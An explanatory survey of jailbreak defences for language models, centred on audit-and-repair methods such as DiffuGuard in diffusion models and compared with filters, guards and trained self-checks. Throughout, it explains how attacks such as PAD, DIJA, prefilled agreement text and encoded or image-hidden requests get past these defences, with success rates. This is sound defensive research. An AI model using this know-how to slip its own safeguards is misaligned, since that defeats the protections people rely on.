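# Audit-and-repair defences against jailbreaks, and how well they combine with other defences

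## What audit-and-repair does and where it acts

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is an input written to get around that training. Audit-and-repair defences against jailbreaks work in two steps. The audit decides whether a draft, or the model's internal state while drafting, looks unsafe. If it does, the repair replaces the flagged text with newly generated text. The name comes from *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which introduced such a defence for diffusion language models. These models draft many words at once. Systems that critique and rewrite the finished answers of ordinary chatbots use the same two steps.

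In a harmless example, a bakery has trained its chatbot never to give out the recipe for the house cake. A customer disguises a request for the recipe well enough that the chatbot, with no other defence, would write a paragraph about the shop's history and then the recipe.

An input filter examines the customer's message before the chatbot answers. If the message looks suspicious, the customer gets a refusal; otherwise, the chatbot answers and reveals the recipe. Generation-time guidance acts while the chatbot is writing. At each step, the bakery's software lowers the probability of words that lead towards the recipe, or pushes the model's internal state in a safer direction. An output filter checks the finished answer, detects the recipe and withholds the whole answer, including the shop's history. An audit that triggers a repair also detects the recipe, but the software then erases only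 that part and has the model rewrite it, so the customer still gets the shop's history and perhaps a suggestion to visit the shop.

Repair keeps the harmless part of an answer, which blocking would discard. However, it relies on the same model that produced the harmful answer, so the repaired answer can still be harmful.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), groups the defences that leave a model's weights unchanged by the same places: the input, the output and the process of generation. The categories overlap somewhat. The survey lists a method that changes word probabilities during generation under "output", and one in which the model evaluates its own partial answer and rewinds, which is close to audit-and-repair, under "process". Guidance is easier to distinguish in diffusion models. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park,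 2026) describes a method that steers the drafting steps away from a small collection of known unsafe texts instead of filtering the final output.

Two cheap defences on the input side keep turning up as the things researchers compare audit-and-repair with, or add it to. A perplexity filter rejects text that another language model finds improbable. For a text of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

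$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

so if the second model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the model LLaMA-2-7B scored each prompt, and any prompt above a fixed threshold got a refusal. This suits attacks that append a string of near-gibberish found by automated search. A jailbreak in fluent English gives the filter little to catch. A self-reminder is a safety instruction added to the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places ahead of the user's message. The version in *DiffuGuard* told the model to refuse harmful requests politely, to leave out actionable detail and to suggest a safe alternative where it could. A self-reminder blocks nothing by itself: it works only as far as the model follows it.

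### How often jailbreaks work

To measure a defence, researchers run a set of attack prompts and pass each final answer to a judge, which may be a model, a classifier or a person, and which labels the answer harmful or safe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that the judge labels harmful:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(T_j)=\text{harmful}\right],$$

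where $T_j$ is the answer to the $j$-th of $N$ attack prompts. Residual attack success is the same fraction with the defence switched on. If 40 of 100 disguised requests get the recipe out of the bare bakery chatbot, and 10 still do with a defence running, the residual attack success is 10%. Only the final answer counts. An audit that catches the recipe, followed by a repair that writes it out again in other words, is a successful attack.

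For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced for the AI consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 hazardous requests in eleven categories of harm to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), once in plain form and again inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% in plain form to 18.65% with the jailbreaks. They kept only requests that at least two of twelve screening models had answered unsafely, so the plain-form figure is not a rate for ordinary use.

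The rise in unsafe answers varied widely between models. It was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models and 3.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Three other large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether those three recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or produced answers that the judge misread. Results also varied with the kind of request and the kind of disguise. Requests about violent crime drew unsafe answers 1.56% of the time when plain and 16.67% when disguised. The rate reached 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, but stayed below 15% for attacks that only alter the surface of the request, for instance by encoding it.

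These percentages come from an automated judge with large errors. When checked against human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. The second error rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers could never report an overall unsafe rate below 37.9%. The human-labelled answers must therefore have been harder to judge than the typical benchmark answer, so these error rates can't be used to correct the headline figures. Part of the rise from 11% to 19% may also be judge error, because answers to disguised prompts are harder to label than answers to plain ones. The large gaps between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

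### How the two kinds of model write

All eight of those models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time from left to right. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities,

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and each new token depends on everything before it and on nothing after it.

A masked diffusion language model instead generates text by filling in blanks. The standard example is LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). They hid a random share of the tokens in each text, from none to all, and trained the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write an answer, the model starts from the prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank at once. The sampling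 program keeps the predictions in which the model has most confidence (roughly, the most probable ones) and turns the others back into blanks, which is called remasking. If time runs from 1 (all blank) to 0 (finished), a step from time $t$ to time $s$ remasks a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions.

Suppose someone asks the bakery's chatbot when the shop opens, and the answer has six positions and three equal steps. The program remasks two thirds of the six predictions, then half of the remaining four, then none, so it keeps two tokens per step. The confidences here are invented:

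| Step | Prediction for each blank, with confidence | Kept | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Our 0.41, open 0.88, at 0.62, eight 0.35, in 0.30, morning 0.71 | open, morning | □ open □ □ □ morning |
| 2 | We 0.83, at 0.91, eight 0.44, each 0.52 | We, at | We open at □ □ morning |
| 3 | nine 0.58, each 0.77 | nine, each | We open at nine each morning |

The model settled on the last word of the answer before the first. It could drop "Our" and "eight" because it had predicted them but left their positions blank. "Open" and "morning" were permanent after step 1. As *MDPO* (2025) points out, LLaDA's usual rule can remask only positions that were still blank when the step began, so a token kept at one step is kept at every later step. *MDPO* proposes a rule that can also remask earlier tokens. Without an addition like this, a diffusion model has no more chance than an autoregressive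 model to take back a bad word, and a repair has to provide that chance by remasking finished text.

For longer answers, Nie and colleagues can also divide the response into blocks. The model generates the blocks from left to right, completing each by the procedure above before starting the next, but it does not generate the tokens within a block in that order.

### Why early tokens steer the rest

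Every token the model keeps becomes context for all later predictions. Li and colleagues call the result denoising-path dependence. To test it, they had LLaDA answer jailbreak prompts over 64 steps, forced the first position to "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and recorded how often the attack still worked. Earlier insertions helped more, with an early one lowering attack success by about 22.6 points more than one midway. Conversely, fixing a few words of agreement at the start raised attack success on plainly harmful requests by 76.9 points.

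In that experiment the refusal word was always at the front of the answer, and only its timing varied. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varied the position instead, placing a ready-made refusal sentence at different distances from the start of the blank answer before drafting began. The base version of LLaDA, which has had no training to refuse, gave unsafe answers to 86.26% of harmful requests without the inserted sentence, 7.67% with it near the front, and 41.85% with it three quarters of the way along. Some of that drop may have occurred because the judge's input included the inserted refusal. In the safety-trained version, inserting a sentence agreeing to help raised the rate from 1.29% to 93.93% near the front and to 29.71% three quarters of the way along.

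Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments matter wherever they appear in the answer, but more so near the front. Their results for LLaDA support this better than those for Dream, the other model they tested. In safety-trained Dream, position seems to account for most of the effect. The agreeing sentence produced 74.12% unsafe answers when inserted near the front but only 5.11% when inserted from the halfway point on, compared with 1.92% with no insertion.

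They also tested when a refusal comes too late. At a chosen step, if the model's top prediction for any blank was already "sorry" or "can't", they fixed that word in place. In the base models, this lowered the attack success rate during the first few steps, but after about step 8 the rate gradually returned to its original level. In the safety-trained models, the benefit lasted until between steps 16 and 32.

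An undefended model that ends up complying has often come close to refusing. Wang and colleagues found refusal words among the predictions during drafting in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model committed to them in only 4.1%, compared with 98% of safe answers. Li and colleagues had seen the same conflict within single steps. Under a jailbreak prompt, refusal words and compliance words both got high probabilities at different positions, and the rule that keeps the most confident tokens discarded the refusal whenever its probability was slightly lower. Keeping randomly chosen tokens instead lowered attack success but made the text worse.

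The safety of autoregressive models also depends heavily on the opening words of the answer. A diffusion model, though, may not write the opening words first. *A2D* (2025), which trains diffusion models to stay safe in any writing order, reports that harmful passages can appear at any position and that safety signals fade quickly after the first step. An audit that inspects only the first line of a diffusion model's draft can therefore miss harmful text elsewhere.

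If the software blanks only a few flagged words in a finished draft, the model will fill the gaps to match the unsafe text still around them. This is one reason to blank most of a flagged block before refilling it, as *DiffuGuard* does.

Attackers can use the same tendency. Two attacks built for diffusion models fix parts of the answer in advance, and the model fits its own text around them. DIJA (Diffusion-based LLMs Jailbreak Attack) alternates fixed text with blanks for the model to fill, so the attacker sets the direction of the answer. PAD (Parallel Decoding Jailbreak) exploits the fact that the model drafts many positions at once, placing fixed fragments at several points to pull the answer towards compliance. With no defence running, the two attacks succeeded on 88% to 99% of requests against the four diffusion models that Li and colleagues tested. Jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak,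 a public collection that does not rely on fixing parts of the answer, succeeded on 3% to 73%, though the underlying requests were different.

DIJA needs more access than an ordinary jailbreak because the attacker must set the token sequence from which the model starts. A chat service could presumably deny that access by stripping blanks out of the user's message and always starting its own answer from scratch. A service that fills gaps in users' documents cannot deny it as easily, because it has to accept text with blanks in it. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines have full access, but they can also switch the defence off.

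## Detecting an unsafe generation

An audit can examine a model's text or its hidden states. A hidden state is the list of several thousand numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. In safety-trained models, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests differ enough that a simple classifier can often tell them apart. Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually sees only text.

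Every audit makes two kinds of error. It misses some harmful answers, which then reach the user, and it raises false alarms on some harmless ones. After a false alarm, the software rewrites the answer, which takes time and may make it worse, but the user still gets one. A blocking filter would refuse instead, so an audit followed by a repair can flag answers on weaker evidence than a filter can. But false alarms can still far outnumber the jailbreaks caught, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, an audit that catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would flag about 51 of every 1,000 requests, and 50 of those would be harmless.

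The audits below differ mainly in how much of the answer they use, from none of it to all of it.

### Comparing the full prompt with the bare request

DiffuGuard's audit uses none of the answer. Li and colleagues assume that a jailbreak prompt has two parts: a harmful core, which is the request the attacker cares about, and a template wrapped around it. If the model would refuse the core alone but complies with the whole prompt, the template must have changed the model's internal state. The audit measures how large that change is:

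1. Run the model once on the core alone, and average the output-layer hidden states over all token positions. Call the result $\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}}$.
2. At the first drafting step for the full prompt, average the hidden states in the same way. Call the result $\mathbf{h}_{\text{full}}$.
3. Compute the safety divergence, which is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages:

$$\mathrm{SD} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{full}}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{full}}\rVert}.$$

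4. Flag the draft if the divergence reaches a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1 for all four of their models.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To return to the bakery, suppose that the bare request for the recipe has two tokens and that each hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 5) and (4, 3). They average to (3, 4). If the disguised prompt averages to (4.8, 1.4), the divergence is

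$$1 - \frac{3\times 4.8 + 4\times 1.4}{5\times 5} = 1 - \frac{20}{25} = 0.2,$$

and the audit flags the draft. A milder disguise that moved the average only to (4, 3) would give 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 and pass. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between the two averages.

Li and colleagues describe this as an audit of the generated block, but in their published algorithm both averages come from prompts, and nothing the model wrote in the block enters the calculation. The software could therefore compute the verdict at the first drafting step, long before acting on it. (In the LLaDA tests, it acted only once the whole answer was finished, because the first block and the answer were both 128 tokens long.) For the same reason, the audit can't distinguish a jailbreak that worked from one that failed. If the model refuses a disguised request unaided, the divergence may still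 exceed the threshold, and the software will then rewrite a good refusal.

Attack success depends heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues measured it at three thresholds for PAD and DIJA, the two attacks that fix parts of a diffusion model's answer in advance. The first column of figures comes from a separate test in which they switched off the audit and repair but kept the other half of DiffuGuard, which adds randomness to the choice of tokens.

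| Model and attack | No audit or repair | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 90.00% | 59.62% | 66.73% | 88.46% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.08% | 51.92% | 55.96% | 96.15% |
| Dream, PAD | 98.08% | 31.15% | 46.15% | 75.00% |
| Dream, DIJA | 80.19% | 6.94% | 21.92% | 54.23% |

On LLaDA, a threshold of 0.3 is almost as bad as no audit. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 widens the permitted angle by only about nine degrees, from 37 to 46, but most of the attacks then succeed again. Anyone using this audit on another model would have to tune the threshold again. Li and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for the three settings, so their sweep doesn't show how many harmless requests each one would flag. At the default of 0.1, they found no significant effect on 500 harmless requests written by other language models.

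Some of the remaining attacks succeed because the repair fails, even though the audit detects them. When Li and colleagues had the repair blank 95% of a flagged draft instead of the default 90%, PAD's success rate on LLaDA fell from 59.62% to 30.77%. So in about half of the attacks that succeeded at the default setting, the audit had probably flagged the draft but the repair had failed.

Finding the core is a harder problem. The researchers already knew the core of each PAD and DIJA prompt because they had built the prompts from a list of plain requests, but a deployed system receives only the finished prompt. The published algorithm has a line that splits the prompt into core and template, but no procedure for making the split. The split may be feasible for attacks like PAD and DIJA, since the request tends to stand apart from the fixed fragments. In a role-play jailbreak, the request is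 part of the story, and there may be no clean way to separate it.

The results on the WildJailbreak prompts, which are of the second kind, fit this worry. Attack success was 21.00% on LLaDA and 2.35% on Dream, whether the audit and repair were on or off. Either the audit never fired on these prompts, or the repairs never changed an outcome.

The audit requires only access to the hidden states and one extra pass over the core. It runs once per answer, so it cannot later catch an unsafe answer that it missed. An attacker who knows the formula can also search for a disguise that keeps the divergence low, as a later section discusses.

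### Reading the first block

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, check something the model has actually written. In their tests an answer had at most 128 tokens, in blocks of 32. When the model completes the first block, the software averages the hidden states over that block at a single layer (layer 18 in LLaDA, layer 20 in Dream). A logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is, turns the average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ into a probability that the answer is unsafe:

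$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}}+b)}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a learned constant. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, compared with eight billion in LLaDA. Lee and colleagues built it from examples in WildJailbreak. It doesn't need a split between core and template. It also doesn't need an extra pass through the model, because the model has already computed the hidden states.

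The trigger probability is 0.12 for LLaDA, 0.25 for its successor LLaDA-1.5, and 0.387 for Dream. A weighted sum of −2 gives a probability of 0.119, just under LLaDA's trigger. The software rewrites a LLaDA block even when the classifier estimates only a one-in-eight chance of harm. A filter that blocked answers at such a low threshold would probably annoy its users.

The classifier scores a random harmful generation above a random harmless one about 99% of the time (the area under the ROC curve is 0.988 for LLaDA and 0.992 for Dream). This doesn't measure how often it misses harmful generations or flags harmless ones at the chosen triggers, and the result may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. With the whole defence running on LLaDA, DIJA still succeeded on 63.4% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, through a mix of missed detections and failed repairs. Detection clearly contributed,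 because without it the rate was 84.0%, close to the 85.5% for LLaDA with no defence.

Lee and colleagues have evidence for checking at the end of the first block rather than much earlier or much later. They scored each token by how closely its hidden state matched a direction associated with harmful content. The scores were weak at the start of the first block and strong by its end, so an earlier audit would have had a weaker signal to detect. When they varied the timing on Dream under DIJA, attack success rose from 59.3% with the check a quarter of the way through generation to 76% with the check at the end. They attribute the difference to there being less opportunity to change course later in generation.

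Tokens that look risky also usually keep looking risky without intervention. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of the tokens that looked risky when the model committed to them still looked risky 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps. In failed jailbreaks, the figures were 64% and 60%. A few lasting risky tokens therefore don't prove that an answer is harmful, which supports judging the block as a whole.

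Lee and colleagues also compared a single check with a check after every block, using LLaDA under DIJA. Repeated checks lowered attack success from 59.3% to 52.6%. Refusals on XSTest, a test that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, were almost the same (15.3% and 15.0%). Computation beyond that of an undefended model rose from 19.5% to 39.4%. Lee and colleagues see no meaningful advantage in repeated checks, but that seems too dismissive. Compared with a single check, they reduced successful attacks by about a ninth and increased total computation by about 17%. An operator who cares more about missed attacks than about added computation could reasonably choose them.

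A single check after 32 tokens gives no protection against an answer that starts out harmless and turns harmful in the second block. A false alarm wastes those 32 tokens and also triggers a repair that blanks part of the user's prompt, so a harmless answer may drift away from the question.

### Checking every token

A defence can check an autoregressive model's output each time the model adds a token. *Feature-Aware Malicious Output Detection and Mitigation* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents FMM, which passes the hidden state of every new token at layer 15 to a small classifier. If the classifier labels the token malicious, FMM makes the model generate that token again while steering it towards refusal.

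The classifier is trained only on prompts, though it is used to judge answers. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 150 harmless and 150 malicious prompts, ran them through the model they wanted to protect, and recorded each layer's hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They trained a classifier on each layer's states and kept the layer with the best accuracy on held-out prompts. Using it on answers assumes that the hidden states of a harmful answer in progress resemble those of a harmful request. They support this with a plot in which the hidden states of harmful and harmless outputs form separate clusters, and with the defence's reasonably good results. Under their strongest attack, which gives the model harmful text to continue, the defence reduced the share of Llama 2's responses that a safety classifier marked unsafe from 52.3% to 18.0%.

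Training on 150 samples instead of 30, the smallest set Dong and colleagues tried, cut the unsafe share under the same attack by more than a third from 28.8%, although they call the effect of sample size insignificant. More examples might help further, especially examples taken from answers.

Checking every token makes a false alarm more likely over a whole response. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, independently each time, a 300-token answer would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, FMM did little damage on ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, where Llama 2's reply rate fell from 93.5% to 92.0% and Qwen 2's from 96.0% to 94.7%. This is probably partly because a single flag has little effect. When Dong and colleagues steered only the first malicious token of a response, refusals hardly increased. The model had to be steered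 at token after token before it changed its response, and an isolated false alarm triggers steering only once.

A single miss also matters less because FMM checks again at the next token. These repeated checks let it catch an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, which Dong and colleagues saw some models do. Unlike the first-block classifier, FMM can detect unsafe text at any point in the answer. It can run while the answer is appearing on the user's screen, but it can't retract words the user has already seen. It also needs deeper access to the model than the other methods in this section, since the software has to inspect and alter the model's internal state at every step.

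### Judging the answer as text

An operator without access to hidden states can have a model judge the text. The simplest way is to ask the model that wrote an answer whether the answer is harmful. How well this works depends heavily on the model. When Dong and colleagues compared this self-examination and other defences with FMM, Qwen 2 still replied to 95.5% of ordinary instructions under self-examination, but Llama 2's reply rate fell from 93.5% to 32.0%.

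*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to do the check properly. Its method, ReSA, is based on the observation that a disguise hides the purpose of a request better than the purpose of an answer. The model first summarises its intended answer in one to five sentences, then analyses that summary against a list of safety policies. Finally, it writes the answer or a refusal, which is the only part the user sees. In the bakery, the customer's message might look like a harmless game, but a summary of the planned answer would reveal that it lists the cake's ingredients and baking times.

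To build the training data, Cao and colleagues needed summaries of answers that ordinary models refuse to write. They got the answers from a model without safety training and kept those that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. Another model then wrote the analysis, naming the policy that each summary broke. They also included harmless examples, some made to resemble jailbreaks. The full set had 80,426 samples, but training on 500 samples gave comparable safety.

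The check catches most harmful plans but is weaker against well-disguised requests. Cao and colleagues scored the summaries and the final answers with the same evaluator, on a scale where 1 means harmless. For harmful requests in plain form, the summaries averaged 0.62 and the final answers 0.98, so the check stopped nearly everything. For disguised prompts that an attacking model had refined against GPT-4o-mini, the summaries averaged 0.78 and the final answers 0.90 with Llama 3.1 8B or 0.87 with Qwen2.5 7B, so about half of the measured harm got through. The comparison is rough because a short summary contains less usable detail than a full answer. The summaries probably score as safer than the full answers would, so the comparison may understate how much harm the check stops.

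A second version of ReSA uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for a safe final answer and also for a safe summary. The summaries then average 0.995. Cao and colleagues present this as a way to make the reasoning fit to show to users. But if the model no longer writes harmful plans, the check has almost nothing left to detect, and the protection must come mainly from the training itself.

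The training also reduced false alarms. On XSTest, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 6.4% of the harmless questions before the training and 2.8% after it. However, the check slows the model down. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B needed 77 seconds with the check and 58 without. Cao and colleagues trained a variant that skips the check when a question looks ordinary, which reduced the time to 62 seconds. A jailbreak that looks ordinary enough can avoid this variant's check, but the loss of safety was modest. Against the prompts refined on GPT-4o-mini, the share of the Llama model's answers that Llama Guard judged safe fell from 89.8% to 85.6%.

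ReSA can act before the user sees any of the answer, and it needs no access to hidden states at run time, but it requires retraining the model. Prompting alone did less well. When Cao and colleagues instructed o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, to reflect on safety, it gave safe answers to 74.8% of the same prompts.

SafeBehavior needs neither hidden states nor training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, put a series of questions to an ordinary chat model, and two of its three stages are audits. In the first, the model summarises what the user wants. If the purpose is clearly harmful, the system refuses at once and never drafts an answer. Otherwise the model writes a draft. In the second stage it lists the draft's risks, possible policy violations and supporting evidence, and then gives a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (severe violation). With the threshold $\tau$ at its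 default of 0.3, the score decides what happens next:

- below 0.3, the user gets the draft;
- above 0.7, the user gets a refusal;
- from 0.3 to 0.7, the model revises the draft.

The scoring prompt allows only five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so the middle band contains only 0.5, the one score that leads to a revision. Any $\tau$ above 0.25 and up to 0.5 produces identical decisions. Zhao and colleagues report that the defence is insensitive to $\tau$ and take this as a sign of robustness, but the coarse scale may explain much of this insensitivity.

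They also tested the stages separately. Five attacks succeeded 6% of the time on average with only the request check, 3% with only the draft check, and almost never with both. The gap between the two single checks was widest for an attack disguised as a set of rules for the model, which succeeded 20% of the time with the request check and 6% with the draft check. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' premise that an answer is easier to judge than a disguised request.

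The system flagged none of 150 harmless but borderline requests as attacks. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, and it may not include harmless drafts that scored 0.5 and were revised unnecessarily. A false alarm at either of the other points is worse for the user, who gets a refusal. An obvious attack takes little time to handle because the first stage ends the process, but a harmless request goes through every question, and the user sees nothing until the full draft has been written and analysed.

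### Content that a guard cannot read

All checks on text assume that the checker can understand the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, studied what happens when it can't. They tested guards, which are classifiers that filter a main model's input. The main models accepted text and images, and the attacks hid harmful requests in formats such as pictures, ciphers, formal logic and computer code.

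Guards that process only text blocked 0% of the requests hidden in images. After the main model transcribed the images, the same guards blocked 67% to 90%. One of the five guards could already read images, and transcription raised its block rate by only 17 percentage points. The text-only guards failed because they never received the request, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have helped.

Transcription also increased false alarms, by an amount that depended on the guard. With it, Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and 9 points more of the harmless requests. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points. The harmless requests came from a collection designed to provoke needless refusals, so false alarms would probably increase less on ordinary traffic.

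The main model can decode the transcript into a plain statement of the request for the guards to screen, but in tests this decoding lost information. The transcripts kept 79.6% of the content words in the original requests, while the decoded versions kept 39.6%. This loss can make the guards miss more harmful requests. They blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text, 43.4% of the same requests wrapped in computer code, and only 18% to 27% of the code-wrapped requests after decoding.

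Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step they call reguard. The guard screens both the decoded request and the text before decoding, and blocks the request if it flags either. They counted a harmful request as a success for the attacker if any of eleven encodings got it through. By this strict measure, with no guard, the attacker succeeded on 89% of requests against one main model and 94% against the other. With transcription, decoding and the best guard, the attacker still succeeded on 68% and 70%. Reguard reduced attack success to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard and the model. But with the better-calibrated guards, the system then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests, compared with 26% and 60% for the two main models with no guard. No combination of guard, model and screening steps reduced attack success to 40% while keeping harmless refusals below 70%.

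These guards acted before the main model had written anything, and they needed no access to its weights or hidden states. Their errors are serious because a false alarm blocks the user outright, and a miss leaves only the main model's training to stop the attack.

Zhang and colleagues screened only requests, but an audit of finished answers would have the same weakness if a jailbreak got the model to answer in a cipher. ReSA's summaries might avoid this, because the model has to work out what a request means before it can describe its answer in a few plain sentences. For ciphers this is only a guess, since the attacks Cao and colleagues used relied mostly on rewording, role-play and nested scenarios.

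## Repairing a draft inside a diffusion model

Software can repair a diffusion model's draft by turning some of its tokens back into blanks and running the model again. Later steps rarely correct a draft otherwise, because a model like LLaDA never revises a token it has kept and, as Lee and colleagues found, most tokens that look risky stay that way.

The hard part of a repair is deciding how much of the draft to blank out, because the remaining text, including the jailbreak prompt, will steer the new draft.

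### How DiffuGuard rewrites a block

DiffuGuard's repair starts when the model has finished the first block and the safety divergence has reached its threshold. Li and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Pick 90% of the block's tokens at random and turn them back into blanks. In a block of 128 tokens, about 115 become blank and 13 stay.
2. At every blank, forbid the token that stood there before.
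3. Have the model refill the blanks over eight extra steps. At each step the software keeps the predictions in which the model has most confidence, as in ordinary drafting.

The audit gives a single verdict on the whole block, so it can't tell the software which tokens are the harmful ones.

The ban in step 2 works on the model's scores. For each blank, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

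$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The software sets the former token's logit to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, that token's probability becomes zero, and every other probability grows in proportion:

$$p'_v = \frac{p_v}{1-p_{\text{former}}}.$$

Suppose the bakery's chatbot has drafted ten tokens that give away part of the cake recipe. The repair blanks nine of them, leaving only "the". The table shows two ways the model might refill the blanks.

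| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Cream | the | butter | with | sugar | then | add | four | large | eggs |
| After remasking | □ | the | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Successful repair | Sorry | the | recipe | is | secret | but | you | can | buy | slices |
| Failed repair | Beat | the | soft | butter | and | sugar | and | 4 | eggs | together |

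Before the ban, the model's candidates for position 3 might be "butter" (0.70), "soft" (0.18) and "recipe" (0.12). The ban removes "butter", and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.30, gives "soft" 0.60 and "recipe" 0.40, so the most likely candidate is still a word from the recipe.

The outcome then depends on which predictions the software keeps first. With nine blanks and eight steps, it could keep two predictions in the first step and one in each later step. If the two most confident predictions are "Sorry" and "secret", they become context for the remaining blanks, which makes "recipe" more likely than "soft", and the model writes a refusal. If they are "Beat" and "eggs", the model writes the recipe again.

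The failed repair complies with the ban at every position. "Beat" replaces "Cream", and "4" replaces "four". "Butter", "sugar" and "eggs" reappear one position away, because the ban applies to each token only at its original position. Banning tokens doesn't rule out a meaning, since there are usually many ways to write the same instruction.

The ban also applies to harmless words such as "with" and "then", so the model may have to avoid the most natural grammar. It can also work against safety, because DiffuGuard's audit sometimes flags a draft in which the model has already refused. If the repair blanks the opening "Sorry", the new draft can't start with that word. Li and colleagues' ablation removed the audit and the whole repair together, so it's unclear how much the ban adds to remasking alone.

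### How much of the draft has to go

Li and colleagues blanked different shares of the block and measured how often PAD and DIJA still succeeded. The figures for 90% come from the default setting.

| Model and attack | 75% blanked (32 tokens left) | 85% (19 left) | 90% (13 left) | 95% (6 left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 88.08% | 79.23% | 59.62% | 30.77% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 63.27% | 57.88% | 51.92% | 26.54% |
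| Dream, PAD | 76.35% | 54.04% | 31.15% | 11.75% |
| Dream, DIJA | 22.50% | 14.62% | 6.94% | 4.05% |

On LLaDA under PAD, blanking three quarters of the draft barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 90.00% with no repair to 88.08%. Raising the blanked share from 90% to 95% of the draft blanks only six or seven more tokens, yet it halves the attack's success rate. That drop is too large to be noise, since two runs of LLaDA's default setting under PAD differed by 2.5 percentage points.

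So the repair works by discarding nearly the whole draft. This weakens the main argument for repairing an answer instead of blocking it, which is that the user keeps the harmless part. If the bakery's chatbot wrote a paragraph of shop history followed by the recipe, DiffuGuard would keep about one word in ten, at random from both, and the history would be lost unless the model happened to write it again.

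Li and colleagues didn't try blanking 100% of the tokens, which would amount to a second attempt at the answer with some words forbidden. That comparison would be useful because the tokens left in place seem to do more harm than good.

PAD and DIJA plant fragments in the answer, which may explain why leaving even a few tokens unblanked matters so much. Li and colleagues write that the repair blanks only tokens outside the prompt, which leaves open whether planted fragments count as part of the prompt. Yusuf and colleagues, who ran DiffuGuard alongside their own defence, describe DiffuGuard as blanking the attacker's tokens too. If they are right, blanking 75% of the block leaves about a quarter of the planted text in place, which may be enough to pull the new draft back towards compliance.

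### Why only the first block

DiffuGuard audits and repairs only the first block of an answer. The model writes each block after reading the earlier ones, so harmful text in the first block tends to lead to more in later blocks. Li and colleagues reason that repairing the first block prevents this. Repairing only one block also limits the extra computation to eight steps, an eighth of the 64 that produced the draft.

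The experiments couldn't test this reasoning because the repair always had access to everything the model had written. For three of the four models, the first block was the whole 128-token answer, and the fourth, Dream, ran without blocks.

With the shorter 32-token blocks that Lee and colleagues used, DiffuGuard's repair would cover only a quarter of the answer. That might be enough against an ordinary jailbreak, because the later blocks are still blank when the repair runs, and a refusal in the first block would steer them. PAD and DIJA are harder to stop because their planted fragments are already in the later blocks, where the repair can't remove them, and influence both the refilled first block and everything after it.

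Short blocks are also a problem when an answer begins harmlessly. Even if the audit correctly flagged the attack, the repair would rewrite 32 harmless tokens, and nothing would check the harmful ones that follow.

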